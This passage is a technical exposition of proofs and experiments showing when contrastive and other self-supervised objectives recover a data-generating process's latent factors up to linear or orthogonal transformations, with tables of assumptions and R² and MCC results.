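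If the outputs instead have length 1, as in most implementations, an exact match requires κτ = 1. Zaliaduonis and colleagues derive this condition from the bound that dot products of unit vectors lie between −1 and 1. That bound only implies κτ ≤ 1, but the argument about dimensions rules out smaller values.

A mismatch can make perfect recovery suboptimal. Suppose κ = 2 as before, but τ = 0.1 and the outputs have length 1. For an encoder that recovers the angle perfectly, q_h makes a partner 90 degrees from the anchor about 22,000 times less likely than one at the anchor's angle, whereas the true ratio is about 7. This encoder has a limiting loss of 0.97, while a constant encoder has a loss of 0. Shortening the first encoder's outputs to √0.2 ≈ 0.45 lowers its loss to −0.57.

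A third output coordinate would also solve the problem. The encoder that returns (0.45z₁, 0.45z₂, 0.89) has outputs of length 1 and the same optimal loss of −0.57. The last coordinate is constant, so it adds the same amount to every similarity and cancels out of the softmax. The outputs form a circle of latitude near the pole of a sphere and still contain the factors up to a rotation, a scale and a shift. Extra dimensions cannot help if κτ is greater than 1, because the squared length of the constant part, ‖m‖² = 1 − τκ, would have to be negative. The theorem does not cover that case, although experiments have found good linear recovery in it.

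### A proof without differentiability

The assumption that f and h are differentiable can fail for neural networks. In their main experiments, Zimmermann and colleagues used leaky ReLU units, which have a kink at zero, so the resulting functions are not differentiable everywhere. The argument with axes in step three avoids derivatives, but it needs the dot-product equation to hold at the specific points e₁, …, e_N. Matching the distributions only guarantees the equation for almost all pairs, meaning all except a set of probability zero. If h is discontinuous, the axes might be among the exceptions.

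Zaliaduonis and colleagues solved this problem in 2026. They convert dot products into distances. With κτ = 1 and outputs of length 1,

‖h(z) − h(z̃)‖² = 2 − 2h(z)·h(z̃) = 2 − 2z·z̃ = ‖z − z̃‖²

for almost every positive pair. The von Mises–Fisher density is above zero everywhere on the sphere, so any set of pairs with probability zero among positives also has probability zero among independently drawn points. The encoder therefore preserves the distance between almost any two points. This inference fails if augmentation leaves some factors fixed, because positive pairs then cover only part of the sphere around each anchor.

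By the Mazur–Ulam theorem of 1932, any map from one normed space onto another that preserves all distances is affine. Zaliaduonis and Gatidis (2026), in *A Probabilistic Generalization of the Mazur-Ulam Theorem*, extended this to maps h on N-dimensional Euclidean space that preserve almost all distances. Their proof is elementary. A pair of points is called good if h preserves the distance between them.

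1. Almost every pair is good, so almost every point forms good pairs with almost all other points.
2. Choose N + 1 points a₀, …, a_N, one after another, so that every two of them form a good pair and no flat (N − 1)-dimensional subspace contains them all. For the clock, this means three points that do not lie on one line. Such a choice is always possible because each requirement to form a good pair excludes only a set of probability zero, and the rest of the sphere does not fit in a flat subspace.
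3. Let vᵢ = aᵢ − a₀ and wᵢ = h(aᵢ) − h(a₀). Distances determine dot products through the identity vᵢ·vⱼ = ½(‖vᵢ‖² + ‖vⱼ‖² − ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²), so vᵢ·vⱼ = wᵢ·wⱼ for all i and j. If V and W are the matrices with these vectors as columns, VᵀV = WᵀW, and the matrix Q = WV⁻¹ is orthogonal. The map H(x) = Q(x − a₀) + h(a₀) then agrees with h at all N + 1 points.
4. Almost every other point z forms good pairs with all N + 1 chosen points. For such a z, h(z) and H(z) have the same distances to h(a₀), …, h(a_N). These distances determine a point uniquely, so h(z) = H(z).

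The last step works like locating a position from its distances to known landmarks. In a plane, the distances to two landmarks leave two candidates, which are mirror images. The distance to a third landmark that is not on the line through the first two shows which candidate is correct.

H could still include a shift as well as an orthogonal matrix A. But the factors and the representations both lie on spheres centred at the origin, so the shift must be zero. This leaves h(z) = Az for almost every z. Exceptions can't be ruled out for an unrestricted encoder, because changing its output for a single image would not change the average loss.

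This version of the theorem also covers mixing functions with jumps. In one test case, Zaliaduonis and colleagues cut the sphere into patches and rotate each patch separately, which creates jumps between neighbouring patches. The optimal encoder has to undo these jumps, which the proof allows.

### What each assumption contributes

| Assumption | Its role in the proof |
|---|---|
| Uniform factors | Turns the average over negatives into the integral C_h(z) in step one |
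| Infinitely many negatives | Gives the cross-entropy limit in step one; another proof avoids it |
| Von Mises–Fisher positives | Gives p an exponent that q_h can match in step two |
| Injective g and flexible encoder | Ensure that some encoder achieves the match in step two |
| Global minimum | Ensures that the trained encoder is one that achieves it |
| Fixed output length √(τκ) | Makes the constants C_h(z) and C_p cancel in step two |
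| Matching dimension | Makes a₁, …, a_N a complete set of axes in step three |
| Differentiability | Supports the Jacobian argument in step three; other proofs avoid it |

**Negatives.** The theorem does not really depend on having infinitely many. Rusak and colleagues give a proof for any fixed number M ≥ 1 of a result that Matthes, Han and Shen (2023), in *Towards a Unified Framework of Contrastive Learning for Disentangled Representations*, had already established. The average loss is a fixed entropy plus the average divergence between the true probabilities that each candidate is the positive and the encoder's softmax shares. The divergence is zero exactly when the similarity matches van den Oord and colleagues' density ratio:

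h(z)·h(z̃)/τ = c(z) + log( p(z̃ | z) / p(z̃) )

where c depends only on the anchor and cancels out of the softmax. For uniform factors and von Mises–Fisher positives, the logarithm equals κ z·z̃ plus a constant. With the required output length, setting z̃ = z removes the remaining terms and gives the equation of step two again. Even a single negative per anchor is therefore enough in principle, as long as the loss is still an average over the whole data distribution.

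The same formula shows why the factors must be uniform. If the hand points near 12 o'clock twice as often as near 6, the term −log p(z̃) makes the optimal similarity log 2 ≈ 0.69 lower for partners near 12 o'clock than for partners near 6. A rotated copy of the true factors cannot produce this difference, because its dot products depend only on the angle between the two hands.

Matthes and colleagues describe this more generally. They allow positive pairs of the form

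p(z̃ | z) = Q(z̃) exp(−d(z, z̃)) / Z(z),

where d is a distance, Q makes some partners more likely than others and Z(z) normalises the density. Plain InfoNCE implicitly assumes that Q equals the distribution p of the factors, which is true when both are constant. Their remedy is to add a trainable function of the partner's representation to the similarity. At the optimum it absorbs the difference between log p and log Q, so the factors no longer need to be uniform.

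The shape of the pair distribution has to fit the loss, though its concentration κ may be unknown if the encoder can adjust the length of its outputs. The dot product works as the similarity measure because the exponent of the von Mises–Fisher density is also a dot product. A different distribution of pairs would need a different similarity measure. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) concludes that a contrastive objective identifies only the generative model it was built for.

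### Why no other method could remove the rotation

The easy half of the theorem concerns InfoNCE, but under these assumptions the data don't determine the orthogonal transformation either. Locatello and colleagues' argument about two indistinguishable worlds applies here too. Let the second world have true factors z′ = Az, for some orthogonal matrix A, and mixing function g′(z′) = g(A⁻¹z′). The new factors are also uniform on the sphere, and since z′·z̃′ = z·z̃, their positive pairs follow the same von Mises–Fisher distribution. Both worlds therefore produce the same pairs of images with the same frequencies. On the clock, this is like measuring angles from 1 o'clock instead of 12, or counting them anticlockwise.

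Zaliaduonis and colleagues prove a general version of this for the cross-entropy. If an invertible change of factors m preserves the distributions of the factors and of the pairs, the recovery maps h(z) and h(m(z)) have the same loss. For von Mises–Fisher pairs, preserving the pair distribution means that m(z)·m(z̃) = z·z̃, and by step three only orthogonal transformations do this. A pair distribution with fewer symmetries allows fewer such changes, and for some such distributions Zimmermann and colleagues prove recovery up to the order, sign and scale of the factors.

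## Other guarantees of linear recovery

The proof for InfoNCE matches the encoder's softmax to the true distribution of pairs. Language models also use a softmax over dot products to predict the next word, and image classifiers use one to predict a class. A similar argument gives linear recovery for some of these models, while methods without a softmax need a different proof.

### Two models with the same outputs

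Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied models that choose an answer y from a set of candidates with probability

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·w(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x)·w(y′)).

Here f(x) is an N-dimensional representation of the input, and w(y) is the vector for candidate y. In a classifier, w(y) is the row of the last weight matrix for class y. In GPT-2 and GPT-3, x is the text so far and y is the next word or word fragment. In contrastive learning, the candidates are the positive and the negatives.

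Suppose two models of this form give the same probabilities for every input. Their representations are then linear transformations of each other, under one condition on the candidates:

1. Take two candidates, a and b. The denominators cancel in the ratio p(a | x)/p(b | x). Since the ratio is the same in both models, taking logarithms gives (w₁(a) − w₁(b))·f₁(x) = (w₂(a) − w₂(b))·f₂(x).
2. Choose N such pairs of candidates and write the difference vectors as the columns of two N × N matrices, L₁ and L₂. Then L₁ᵀf₁(x) = L₂ᵀf₂(x).
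3. If both matrices are invertible, f₁(x) = Af₂(x) with A = (L₁ᵀ)⁻¹L₂ᵀ. This matrix is the same for every x.

The diversity condition is that L₁ and L₂ are invertible, which requires at least N + 1 candidates. With two classes and a two-dimensional representation, for example, there is only one difference vector. If it points along the first axis, the second coordinate of f(x) can take any value without changing the probabilities. Roeder and colleagues consider the condition mild, because randomly initialised vectors are almost never linearly dependent. But the condition fails if the vectors w(y) collapse onto a lower-dimensional subspace during training.

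The ambiguity is smaller if w is the encoder itself, as in SimCLR. Substituting f₁ = Af₂ into step 1 gives uᵀAᵀAf₂(x) = uᵀf₂(x) for every difference u between two representations. Under the diversity condition, this implies AᵀA = I, so A is orthogonal.

This result compares two models with each other and does not involve the true factors. Suppose there are three classes, and the log-odds of the first two against the third are z₁³ and z₂, where z₁ is an object's position and z₂ its colour. Every two-dimensional model that reproduces these probabilities represents (z₁³, z₂) up to a linear map. Separate training runs would therefore agree up to a linear map, but none would encode position linearly. In Nelson and colleagues' terms, the representation is statistically but not structurally identifiable.

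The theorem also requires exactly equal probabilities. According to Nelson and colleagues, later work by Nielsen and others showed that two language models can be close in Kullback–Leibler divergence without having similar representations. Nelson and colleagues extended the agreement between runs to earlier layers. If the layers above stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, the representations agree up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error proportional to √(2L + L²). Even when L = 0.01, this square root is 0.14, so the agreement is close only if those layers hardly distort distances.

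### When the true factors define a model of the same form

The same argument does recover the truth if the true factors themselves give a softmax over dot products. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, assume data of this kind for ordinary supervised classification. Each class c has a fixed vector v_c of length 1, and the factors of its images follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution around v_c with concentration κ. If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

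p(c | z) = exp(κ v_c·z) / Σ_c′ exp(κ v_c′·z).

We can treat this as a second model whose representation is z. A classifier that reproduces these probabilities must represent the factors up to a linear map, provided there are enough class vectors and they point in sufficiently different directions. Reizinger and colleagues prove this for every global minimum of the cross-entropy loss. They prove a similar result for DIET, a self-supervised method that treats each training image as its own class. If the weight vectors of its classifier have length 1, DIET recovers the factors up to an orthogonal transformation and a scale.

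In simulations with 100 classes and κ = 10, supervised training reached an R² of 99.8% for five factors, 97.2% for ten and 82.1% for twenty. When the images clustered more tightly around their class vectors (κ = 50), R² for five factors fell to 65.5%.

Reizinger and colleagues also trained classifiers on benchmark images with known factors. On Shapes 3D, a set of images of rendered objects in a room, they trained a network only to recognise the object's category. A linear readout from this network predicted the object's size with a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.21 from raw pixels. The theorem does not explain this result, because size and category vary independently in the dataset and a classifier could discard size without losing accuracy. The network had 512 output dimensions, far more than the task needed, and may have kept size as a by-product.

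### Four contrastive losses

Contrastive learning does not need a softmax for linear recovery either. Matthes and colleagues proved affine recovery for InfoNCE and three other losses: noise-contrastive estimation (NCE), which classifies single pairs as related or unrelated, the spectral contrastive loss, and a loss known as NWJ after its inventors. Let r be the density ratio p(x̃ | x)/p(x̃), and let u = exp(−δ), where δ is the dissimilarity the model assigns to the pair. For each pair, two of the losses amount to minimising

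u − r log u (NWJ) and u² − 2ru (spectral).

Setting either derivative to zero gives u = r. NCE has the same solution, and InfoNCE determines u up to a factor that depends only on the anchor. All four objectives therefore fit the same density ratio. If the model uses the distance that governs the true pairs, and trainable functions absorb the terms that depend on only one member of a pair, the encoder must preserve distances between factors. On a connected latent space of matching dimension, this makes the recovery map affine.

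Some of the losses are harder to train than others. Matthes and colleagues tested them on 3DIdent, a set of rendered images in which an object's position, rotation and lighting vary. With Gaussian pairs and unbounded outputs, R² was 98.1% for NCE, 97.9% for InfoNCE, 94.0% for NWJ and 71.1% for the spectral loss. In a simple example with two factors, the spectral loss appeared to get stuck in a local minimum. NCE, NWJ and the spectral loss also need the right constant offset in δ. Fixing it at zero lowered MCC by more than 20% on average in one setting. InfoNCE doesn't need the offset because a constant cancels out of the softmax.

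### Gaussian factors without negatives

LeJEPA combines alignment with SIGReg and has no density ratio to fit, so Klindt and colleagues needed a different proof. They assume N independent standard Gaussian factors and generate the second member of a pair by

z̃ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh standard Gaussian noise. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation of each factor across the pair. They also assume that SIGReg has fully succeeded, so the outputs have mean zero, variance 1 and no correlation with each other. The alignment loss is then

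E‖h(z̃) − h(z)‖² = 2N − 2 Σᵢ E[hᵢ(z̃)hᵢ(z)].

Minimising it means finding the output coordinates with the highest total correlation across pairs.

Klindt and colleagues compare linear and nonlinear coordinates by writing each as a sum of Hermite polynomials. For a single factor z, the first three after the constant are z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. If z is a standard Gaussian variable, Hermite polynomials are uncorrelated, and any function of z with finite variance is a weighted sum of them. With several factors, the sum also includes products such as z₁z₂, which has degree 2.

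The noise weakens the higher degrees more. For degree 2, averaging over η gives

E[z̃² − 1 | z] = ρ²z² + (1 − ρ²) − 1 = ρ²(z² − 1).

In general, a part of degree d has correlation ρᵈ across the pair, and parts of different degrees are uncorrelated. If w_d is the share of a coordinate's variance at degree d, the coordinate's correlation across the pair is

w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + … ≤ ρ.

Equality holds only if w₁ = 1, which means that the coordinate is linear.

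Suppose ρ = 0.9 and 80% of a coordinate's variance is linear while 20% is cubic, as in

h(z) = √0.8 z + √0.2 (z³ − 3z)/√6.

Its correlation across the pair is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.729 ≈ 0.866, below the 0.9 of a linear coordinate. It therefore adds about 0.268 to the alignment loss, while a linear coordinate adds 0.2.

Each optimal coordinate is therefore qᵢ·z, where qᵢ has length 1. Since the outputs are uncorrelated, these vectors are perpendicular, so h(z) = Qz for an orthogonal matrix Q. The proof does not assume differentiability. Klindt and colleagues checked it in the proof assistant Lean, taking standard results such as the properties of Hermite polynomials as given.

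The proof uses only the means, variances and covariances of the outputs, so it also covers VICReg if training satisfies VICReg's covariance conditions exactly. The parabola (z₁, (z₁² − 1)/√2) satisfies these conditions too, but when ρ = 0.9, its second coordinate has a correlation of only 0.81 across positive pairs, compared with 0.9 for z₂. The alignment loss is therefore lower for (z₁, z₂).

This preference can reverse if the factors have different correlations across pairs. Suppose position has ρ = 0.95 and colour has ρ = 0.9. The squared-position coordinate then has a correlation of 0.95² = 0.9025, slightly higher than colour's. Under covariance conditions alone, the best encoder would return two functions of position and drop colour. Klindt and colleagues observed this kind of substitution in experiments with unequal correlations.

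### Why the factors must be Gaussian

Klindt and colleagues also proved a converse that holds when the factors are independent and have the same distribution in both members of a pair, and the noise does not depend on a factor's value. If every encoder that minimises the alignment loss under the covariance conditions is linear, the factors must be Gaussian.

The proof treats each factor as changing continuously under random noise of constant strength K. If p is the factor's density, its most predictable non-constant function φ satisfies

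K[φ″ + (log p)′φ′] = −λφ,

where λ is the rate at which φ loses its correlation over time. Linear recovery requires φ(z) = z, for a factor with mean zero. Then φ″ = 0 and φ′ = 1, so K(log p)′ = −λz. Integrating gives

log p(z) = −λz²/(2K) + constant,

which is the logarithm of a Gaussian density.

For other distributions, φ still rises or falls throughout, so it preserves the order of a factor's values but distorts their spacing. For example, if a factor wanders between −1 and 1 and bounces off both ends, its distribution is uniform, and the same equation gives φ(z) = sin(πz/2). Moving z from 0 to 0.1 changes φ by 0.156, but moving it from 0.9 to 1 changes φ by only 0.012. A linear regression on φ would still explain about 98.6% of the factor's variance, so recovery can still be good without the exact guarantee. When Klindt and colleagues varied the shape of the factors' distribution, R²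 was highest for Gaussian factors under SIGReg, VICReg and InfoNCE. With heavy-tailed factors, VICReg lost accuracy sooner than the other two.

The converse is consistent with the theorems proving that InfoNCE recovers uniform factors linearly, because InfoNCE fits a whole density ratio, while alignment under covariance conditions uses only one correlation per coordinate.

The factors also need not be Gaussian if the outputs must have exactly the same distribution as the factors. Klindt and colleagues show this for smooth, invertible recovery maps and pairs that differ by a vanishingly small step with the same variance in every direction. The alignment loss is then proportional to the average of σ₁² + … + σ_N², where σ₁, …, σ_N are the factors by which h stretches small steps in N perpendicular directions. Because h leaves the distribution unchanged, the average logarithm of its volume change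 is zero. The loss is then smallest when every σᵢ is 1, which means that h preserves distances. In practice, the true distribution is unknown, so it can't be chosen as the target.

The theorem relies on both Gaussian factors and the linear rule for generating pairs. For example, suppose a factor's value changes sign between the members of a pair when it lies between −1 and 1, and otherwise stays the same. Its distribution remains Gaussian, but its most predictable functions are no longer Hermite polynomials in the same order.

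### What a near-optimal encoder guarantees

Training never reaches the exact optimum, so Klindt and colleagues bound the error of an encoder that comes close. Let δ be the amount by which its alignment loss exceeds that of a linear encoder with the same total variance. Let ε be the distance between its output covariance matrix and the identity, measured as the square root of the sum of squared differences between their entries. If the outputs have mean zero and D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)), some orthogonal matrix Q satisfies

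E‖h(z) − Qz‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)².

The number D limits the variance of the nonlinear part. Moving a share w of a coordinate's variance from degree 1 to degree 2 raises the loss by 2ρ(1 − ρ)w, and moving it to a higher degree raises it more. The squared term limits how far the linear part can be from orthogonal.

For the coordinate that is 80% linear and 20% cubic, δ ≈ 0.068, ε = 0 and D ≈ 0.38. The bound is about 0.52, while the actual error is 0.21. The bound is loose partly because it allows for a quadratic distortion, which is penalized less than a cubic one.

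The bound also depends on how similar the pairs are. At ρ = 0.99, the denominator 2ρ(1 − ρ) is 0.020, compared with 0.18 at ρ = 0.9, so the same excess loss allows about nine times as much nonlinearity. In a test with two factors, Klindt and colleagues found the best recovery, with R² above 0.97, when ρ was 0.9 or 0.95 and SIGReg had a weight of only 0.001 to 0.005. When SIGReg and alignment had equal weight, R² was close to zero.

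### Recovery with thousands of factors

Klindt and colleagues then increased the number of factors from 2 to 4,096, with ρ = 0.95 and batches of 256. They gave the encoder an architecture that could invert the mixing function exactly, so a failure would suggest a problem with the training rather than the encoder's capacity. The table gives R² for selected numbers of factors.

| Factors | Raw observations | SIGReg | VICReg | InfoNCE |
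|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.781 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.951 |
| 8 | 0.728 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.887 |
| 16 | 0.734 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 64 | 0.737 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.648 |
| 128 | 0.739 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.567 |
| 2,048 | 0.768 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.727 |
| 4,096 | 0.768 | 0.663 | 0.652 | 0.727 |

With 64 or more factors, InfoNCE did worse than a linear regression on the raw observations. Klindt and colleagues attribute this to its similarity measure, exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ²), whose width σ they fixed at 1. With 64 perfectly recovered factors, the average squared distance is 6.4 within a positive pair and 128 between random observations. A typical negative has about e⁻¹²² times the weight of the positive, so the loss and its gradient are practically zero. Encoders that distort the factors can also reach a loss near zero, where the gradient is too small to correct them. Matthes and colleagues had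 described the same numerical problem for pairs very close together. Adjusting σ to the number of factors would presumably help, but Klindt and colleagues did not test this.

The fixed width is a less obvious explanation for the scores of 0.95 with two factors and 0.89 with eight. The exact guarantee for plain InfoNCE also requires uniformly distributed factors, so the use of Gaussian factors may account for part of the error.

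With a batch size of 256, all three methods failed at 4,096 factors. Raising the batch size to 1,024 restored SIGReg's R² to 0.999. Klindt and colleagues point out that a batch of 256 is smaller than the number of dimensions, so its covariance matrix cannot have full rank. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the batch was also smaller than the number of dimensions when SIGReg and VICReg succeeded at 2,048 factors, and when SIGReg succeeded at 4,096 with the larger batch.

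The theorem assumes that the encoder has as many outputs as there are factors. In an experiment with eight factors, R² was 0.49 with four outputs, 0.987 with eight and 0.989 with sixteen. With four outputs, the encoder recovered a four-dimensional subspace of the factors almost perfectly and dropped the rest.

Klindt and colleagues also used images of a simulated robot arm whose two joint angles were the factors. With Gaussian angles and ρ = 0.99, R² was 0.95. With angles recorded from a trained controller, the best R² was 0.80 for the shoulder and 0.78 for the wrist, using frames eight steps apart. With consecutive frames, R² was 0.71 for the shoulder and about zero for the wrist. The recorded angles were not Gaussian, had different correlations across pairs and could wrap around a full circle, so the experiment does not show which of these violations lowered R².

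### Separating signal from nuisance

The theorems for contrastive learning and LeJEPA assume that every factor carries over from one member of a pair to the other, with some noise. Real observations also contain nuisance, such as camera noise, that is new each time. An encoder cannot predict the nuisance or the noise in a changing signal, so it is unclear whether it can keep the whole signal while ignoring the nuisance. Earlier theorems avoided this problem by assuming that the signal is identical in both members of a pair.

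Mikulasch and Zenke (2026), in *Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals Under Nuisance*, proved that a randomly changing signal s can be recovered up to an affine transformation from observations x = g(s, n) that also contain nuisance n. The encoder learns to predict its representation r of x from a context c, such as the preceding frames. Training uses latent distribution matching with an added term that maximises mutual information between r and the representation of the context.

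They assume that the nuisance reveals nothing about the context beyond what the signal reveals. In the main case, the signal given the context is Gaussian, with a mean that depends on the context and a covariance that does not, and the model for r has the same form. If training reaches the optimum, recovery follows in four steps:

1. Maximising mutual information makes r retain everything the observation reveals about the context. The probability of each context is therefore the same given r as given s.
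2. By Bayes' rule, p(s | c₁)/p(s | c₀) = p(r | c₁)/p(r | c₀) for any two contexts c₀ and c₁.
3. Each side is a ratio of two Gaussian densities with the same covariance. Its logarithm is therefore linear in s on the left and in r on the right, apart from constants.
4. If the contexts shift the signal's mean in enough independent directions, we can solve these equations for the signal, which gives s = Ar + b.

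The contexts here play the same role as the candidate answers in Roeder and colleagues' proof. If r has as many dimensions as s, the matrix A is invertible and r cannot also encode nuisance. A is also orthogonal up to scale if the noise in both the signal and the model is equally strong in every direction. If r has more dimensions than s, the encoder can store nuisance alongside the signal.

In the proof, mutual information ensures that the representation keeps the predictable signal, and distribution matching makes the representation's relation to that signal affine. Mutual information has no such role when the encoder is already invertible. Assuming that training reaches the optimum is a strong condition, because it also requires the observations to preserve all the information that the signal and context share.

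Mikulasch and Zenke tested the result on sequences of five observations, each with 100 dimensions and 15 nuisance variables. Each signal factor had a correlation of 0.9 with a rotated version of the previous signal. They compared four ways of preventing collapse, each based on a different estimate of entropy. The Stein method estimates how the entropy changes when the representations move, but not the entropy itself. The table gives the average R² over five runs.

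| Entropy estimate | 5 factors | 10 factors | 15 factors | 20 factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Gaussian | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Stein | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The kernel density estimate, which underlies SimCLR, did worst. As in Klindt and colleagues' experiment, methods that compare individual pairs of outputs had more trouble in high dimensions than those that use the covariance of a batch. But the Gaussian estimate had an advantage because the simulated signals were Gaussian.

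Mikulasch and Zenke also paired rendered images so that either the object's properties or the lighting and background carried over, while the rest changed at random. With the Stein method, R² was at least 0.92 for every signal factor in both settings. The Gaussian estimate recovered the spotlight's hue with an R² of only 0.57. The encoder had ten outputs, more than the number of signal factors, and some nuisance information remained in the representation. When only the lighting and background carried over, the Stein representation still predicted one coordinate of the object's position with an R² of 0.64.

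## How well recovery works in experiments, and when it fails

Zimmermann and colleagues first tested their theorem on simulated data, where they knew the true factors. They drew values for ten factors, drew a positive partner for each set of values, and passed both through a network with random weights that served as the mixing function. The encoder received only that network's outputs. For comparison, they scored the raw observations and an encoder trained with the true factors as labels.

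When the factors were spread uniformly on a sphere and the pairs followed a von Mises–Fisher distribution, as the theorem assumes, contrastive learning reached an R² of 99.4%, compared with 67.0% for the raw observations and 99.7% for the encoder trained on labels. The researchers then tested several violations of these assumptions.

| True factors | Noise within a pair | Encoder output | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
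| Uniform on a sphere | Von Mises–Fisher, κ = 1 (matches the theorem) | Sphere | 99.4% |
| Uniform on a sphere | Von Mises–Fisher, κ = 10 | Sphere | 99.9% |
| Uniform on a sphere | Laplace | Sphere | 99.9% |
| Gaussian, on a sphere | Laplace | Sphere | 99.0% |
| Uniform in a box | Gaussian | Unbounded | 99.6% |
| Laplace, unbounded | Gaussian | Unbounded | 98.1% |

Linear recovery therefore hardly depended on the exact shape of the noise, but it did depend on how widely the factors varied. When Zimmermann and colleagues concentrated the factors more and more around one point, R² stayed high at first. It fell sharply once the factors were more concentrated than the noise within a pair, so that a positive looked no more like its anchor than a random negative did.

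MCC was more sensitive. It was 98.6% with factors in a box, Laplace noise, and a loss whose distance measure matched that noise, even when the encoder's output was unbounded. Replacing that loss with one designed for Gaussian noise lowered MCC to 59.7%. Confining the encoder's output to a box as well raised it to 99.8%, even with the Gaussian loss.

### Rendered scenes and video

Zimmermann and colleagues then trained a convolutional network on 3DIdent, a dataset they had created of 250,000 rendered images of a teapot under a spotlight. The images vary in ten factors. Three give the teapot's position, three give its rotation, and the other four give the spotlight's position and the colours of the teapot, the ground and the spotlight. To make a positive pair, they drew a second setting of the factors to go with the first, then used the image in the dataset whose factors were closest to that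 second setting.

| How they made pairs | Encoder output | R² | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian change of factors | Box | 96.7% | 98.3% |
| Gaussian change of factors | Unbounded | 96.4% | 54.9% |
| Laplace change of factors | Box | 96.9% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian change of factors | Sphere | 65.7% | 42.4% |
| Ordinary image augmentations | Sphere | 45.5% | 46.3% |

A linear regression on raw pixels had an R² of only 5.3%, so the encoder had to undo a highly nonlinear mixing. Training with labels gave an R² of 98.7%.

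The results for Gaussian changes fit the predicted rotation. The factors can be recovered linearly almost equally well from the box-shaped and unbounded encoders, but the encoders' MCC scores differ by 43 points. No single coordinate can track a factor better than the best linear combination of all coordinates does, so MCC cannot exceed the square root of R². The box-shaped encoder reached its limit of 98.3%, so each of its coordinates holds essentially one factor. The unbounded encoder's limit was 98.2%, but its MCC was close to the roughly 50% that a random rotation of ten factors gives. The conditions under which Joshi and colleagues found MCC misleading do not apply here, because the factors are independent and there are far more test images than coordinates. R² and MCC cannot distinguish a rotation from other linear mixtures, but the theory predicts that the map for Gaussian pairs preserves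 distances up to scale, as a rotation does.

The low R² for the spherical encoder is a concern because spherical outputs are standard in practice. Zimmermann and colleagues attribute it to trying to fit a box onto a sphere. In *Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance*, Zhang, Ghaemi and colleagues (2026) prove that noise that is the same everywhere in a flat space of factors cannot be the same everywhere on a sphere, whatever the encoder and however many outputs it has. The dot product does not account for this variation. But extra outputs can still help. For example, an encoder that returns (cos z₁, sin z₁, cos z₂, sin z₂)/√2 wraps each of two factors around its own circle. The direction of the noise then changes from place to place but its total amount does not, and the dot product of two outputs depends only on the differences between their factors.

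Ordinary augmentations lowered R² by another 20 points. Zimmermann and colleagues attribute this to a larger mismatch between the changes augmentations cause and those the loss assumes.

Other experiments used real motion from KITTI Masks, a dataset of pedestrian outlines from driving videos. Each positive pair consists of two nearby frames. The factors change sparsely between frames, which fits Laplace noise better than Gaussian noise. With unbounded outputs and frames 0.05 seconds apart, MCC was 77.1% for the Laplace loss and 58.3% for the Gaussian loss. With frames 0.15 seconds apart, the scores were 79.4% and 60.2%. SlowVAE, the best earlier method on this dataset, scored 66.1% and 79.6% at the two spacings, respectively. Restricting outputs to a box raised the Gaussian loss's scores only to 59.9% and 68.4%, a much smaller improvement than on simulated or rendered data. Without R² scores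 for this test, we cannot tell how much of the shortfall comes from rotation and how much from lost or distorted factors.

### When pairs leave some factors unchanged

Recovery fails most severely when some factors never change within a pair. Zaliaduonis and colleagues express the theorem's requirement as a diversity condition: for almost every anchor, the positive must have some chance of falling in any region of the latent space where factors occur. Von Mises–Fisher pairs satisfy this condition, but pairs made only by recolouring images don't, because an object's position stays the same.

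Suppose the factors describe a place on a globe. The first coordinate, u, is the height above the plane of the equator, and the other two, v, give the position within that plane. Both members of a pair share the same latitude but differ in longitude, so u stays fixed while v varies. The negatives come from the whole globe. Zaliaduonis and colleagues prove that an encoder that recovers the globe up to a rotation is then no longer optimal. Their proof uses a map that shrinks the varying coordinates and rescales the result to length 1:

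h_λ(u, v) = (u, λv) / √(‖u‖² + λ²‖v‖²), with λ slightly below 1.

On the globe, this moves every place towards the nearer pole. The map has a lower loss than any rotation for two reasons:

1. **Alignment improves.** The dot product within a pair becomes (‖u‖² + λ²v·ṽ)/(‖u‖² + λ²‖v‖²). For two places at 45 degrees north and 60 degrees of longitude apart, it rises from 0.75 at λ = 1 to about 0.78 at λ = 0.9. The gain is roughly proportional to 1 − λ.
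2. **Uniformity hardly changes.** The true factors are already evenly spread, which is where the uniformity term is smallest. A small distortion therefore raises this term only in proportion to (1 − λ)², which is negligible when λ is close enough to 1.

All rotations have the same loss as the undistorted globe, so h_λ has a lower loss than any of them. A more flexible encoder makes the problem worse, because it can represent more of the distorted solutions.

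The diversity condition requires more than variation in every factor. Pairs that can differ in every direction, but only up to a limited distance, also violate it because the positive can never reach the far side of the sphere. However, the proof that rotations stop being optimal when the condition is violated covers only the case where some coordinates stay fixed.

Zaliaduonis and colleagues tested this on a sphere in three dimensions with five mixing functions. The table shows the average R² over five runs. The encoder was a general-purpose network in every column except the last.

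| Mixing function | All factors vary | First factor fixed | Fixed, corrected loss | Fixed, encoder built to invert g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (identity) | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Linear | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Random invertible network | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.60 | – |
| Separately rotated patches | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Spiral | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

In the identity case, the encoder received the true factors as input and only had to return them. Its R² still fell from 1.00 to 0.06 when the first factor stayed fixed within pairs. The spiral was an exception, but its results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.33.

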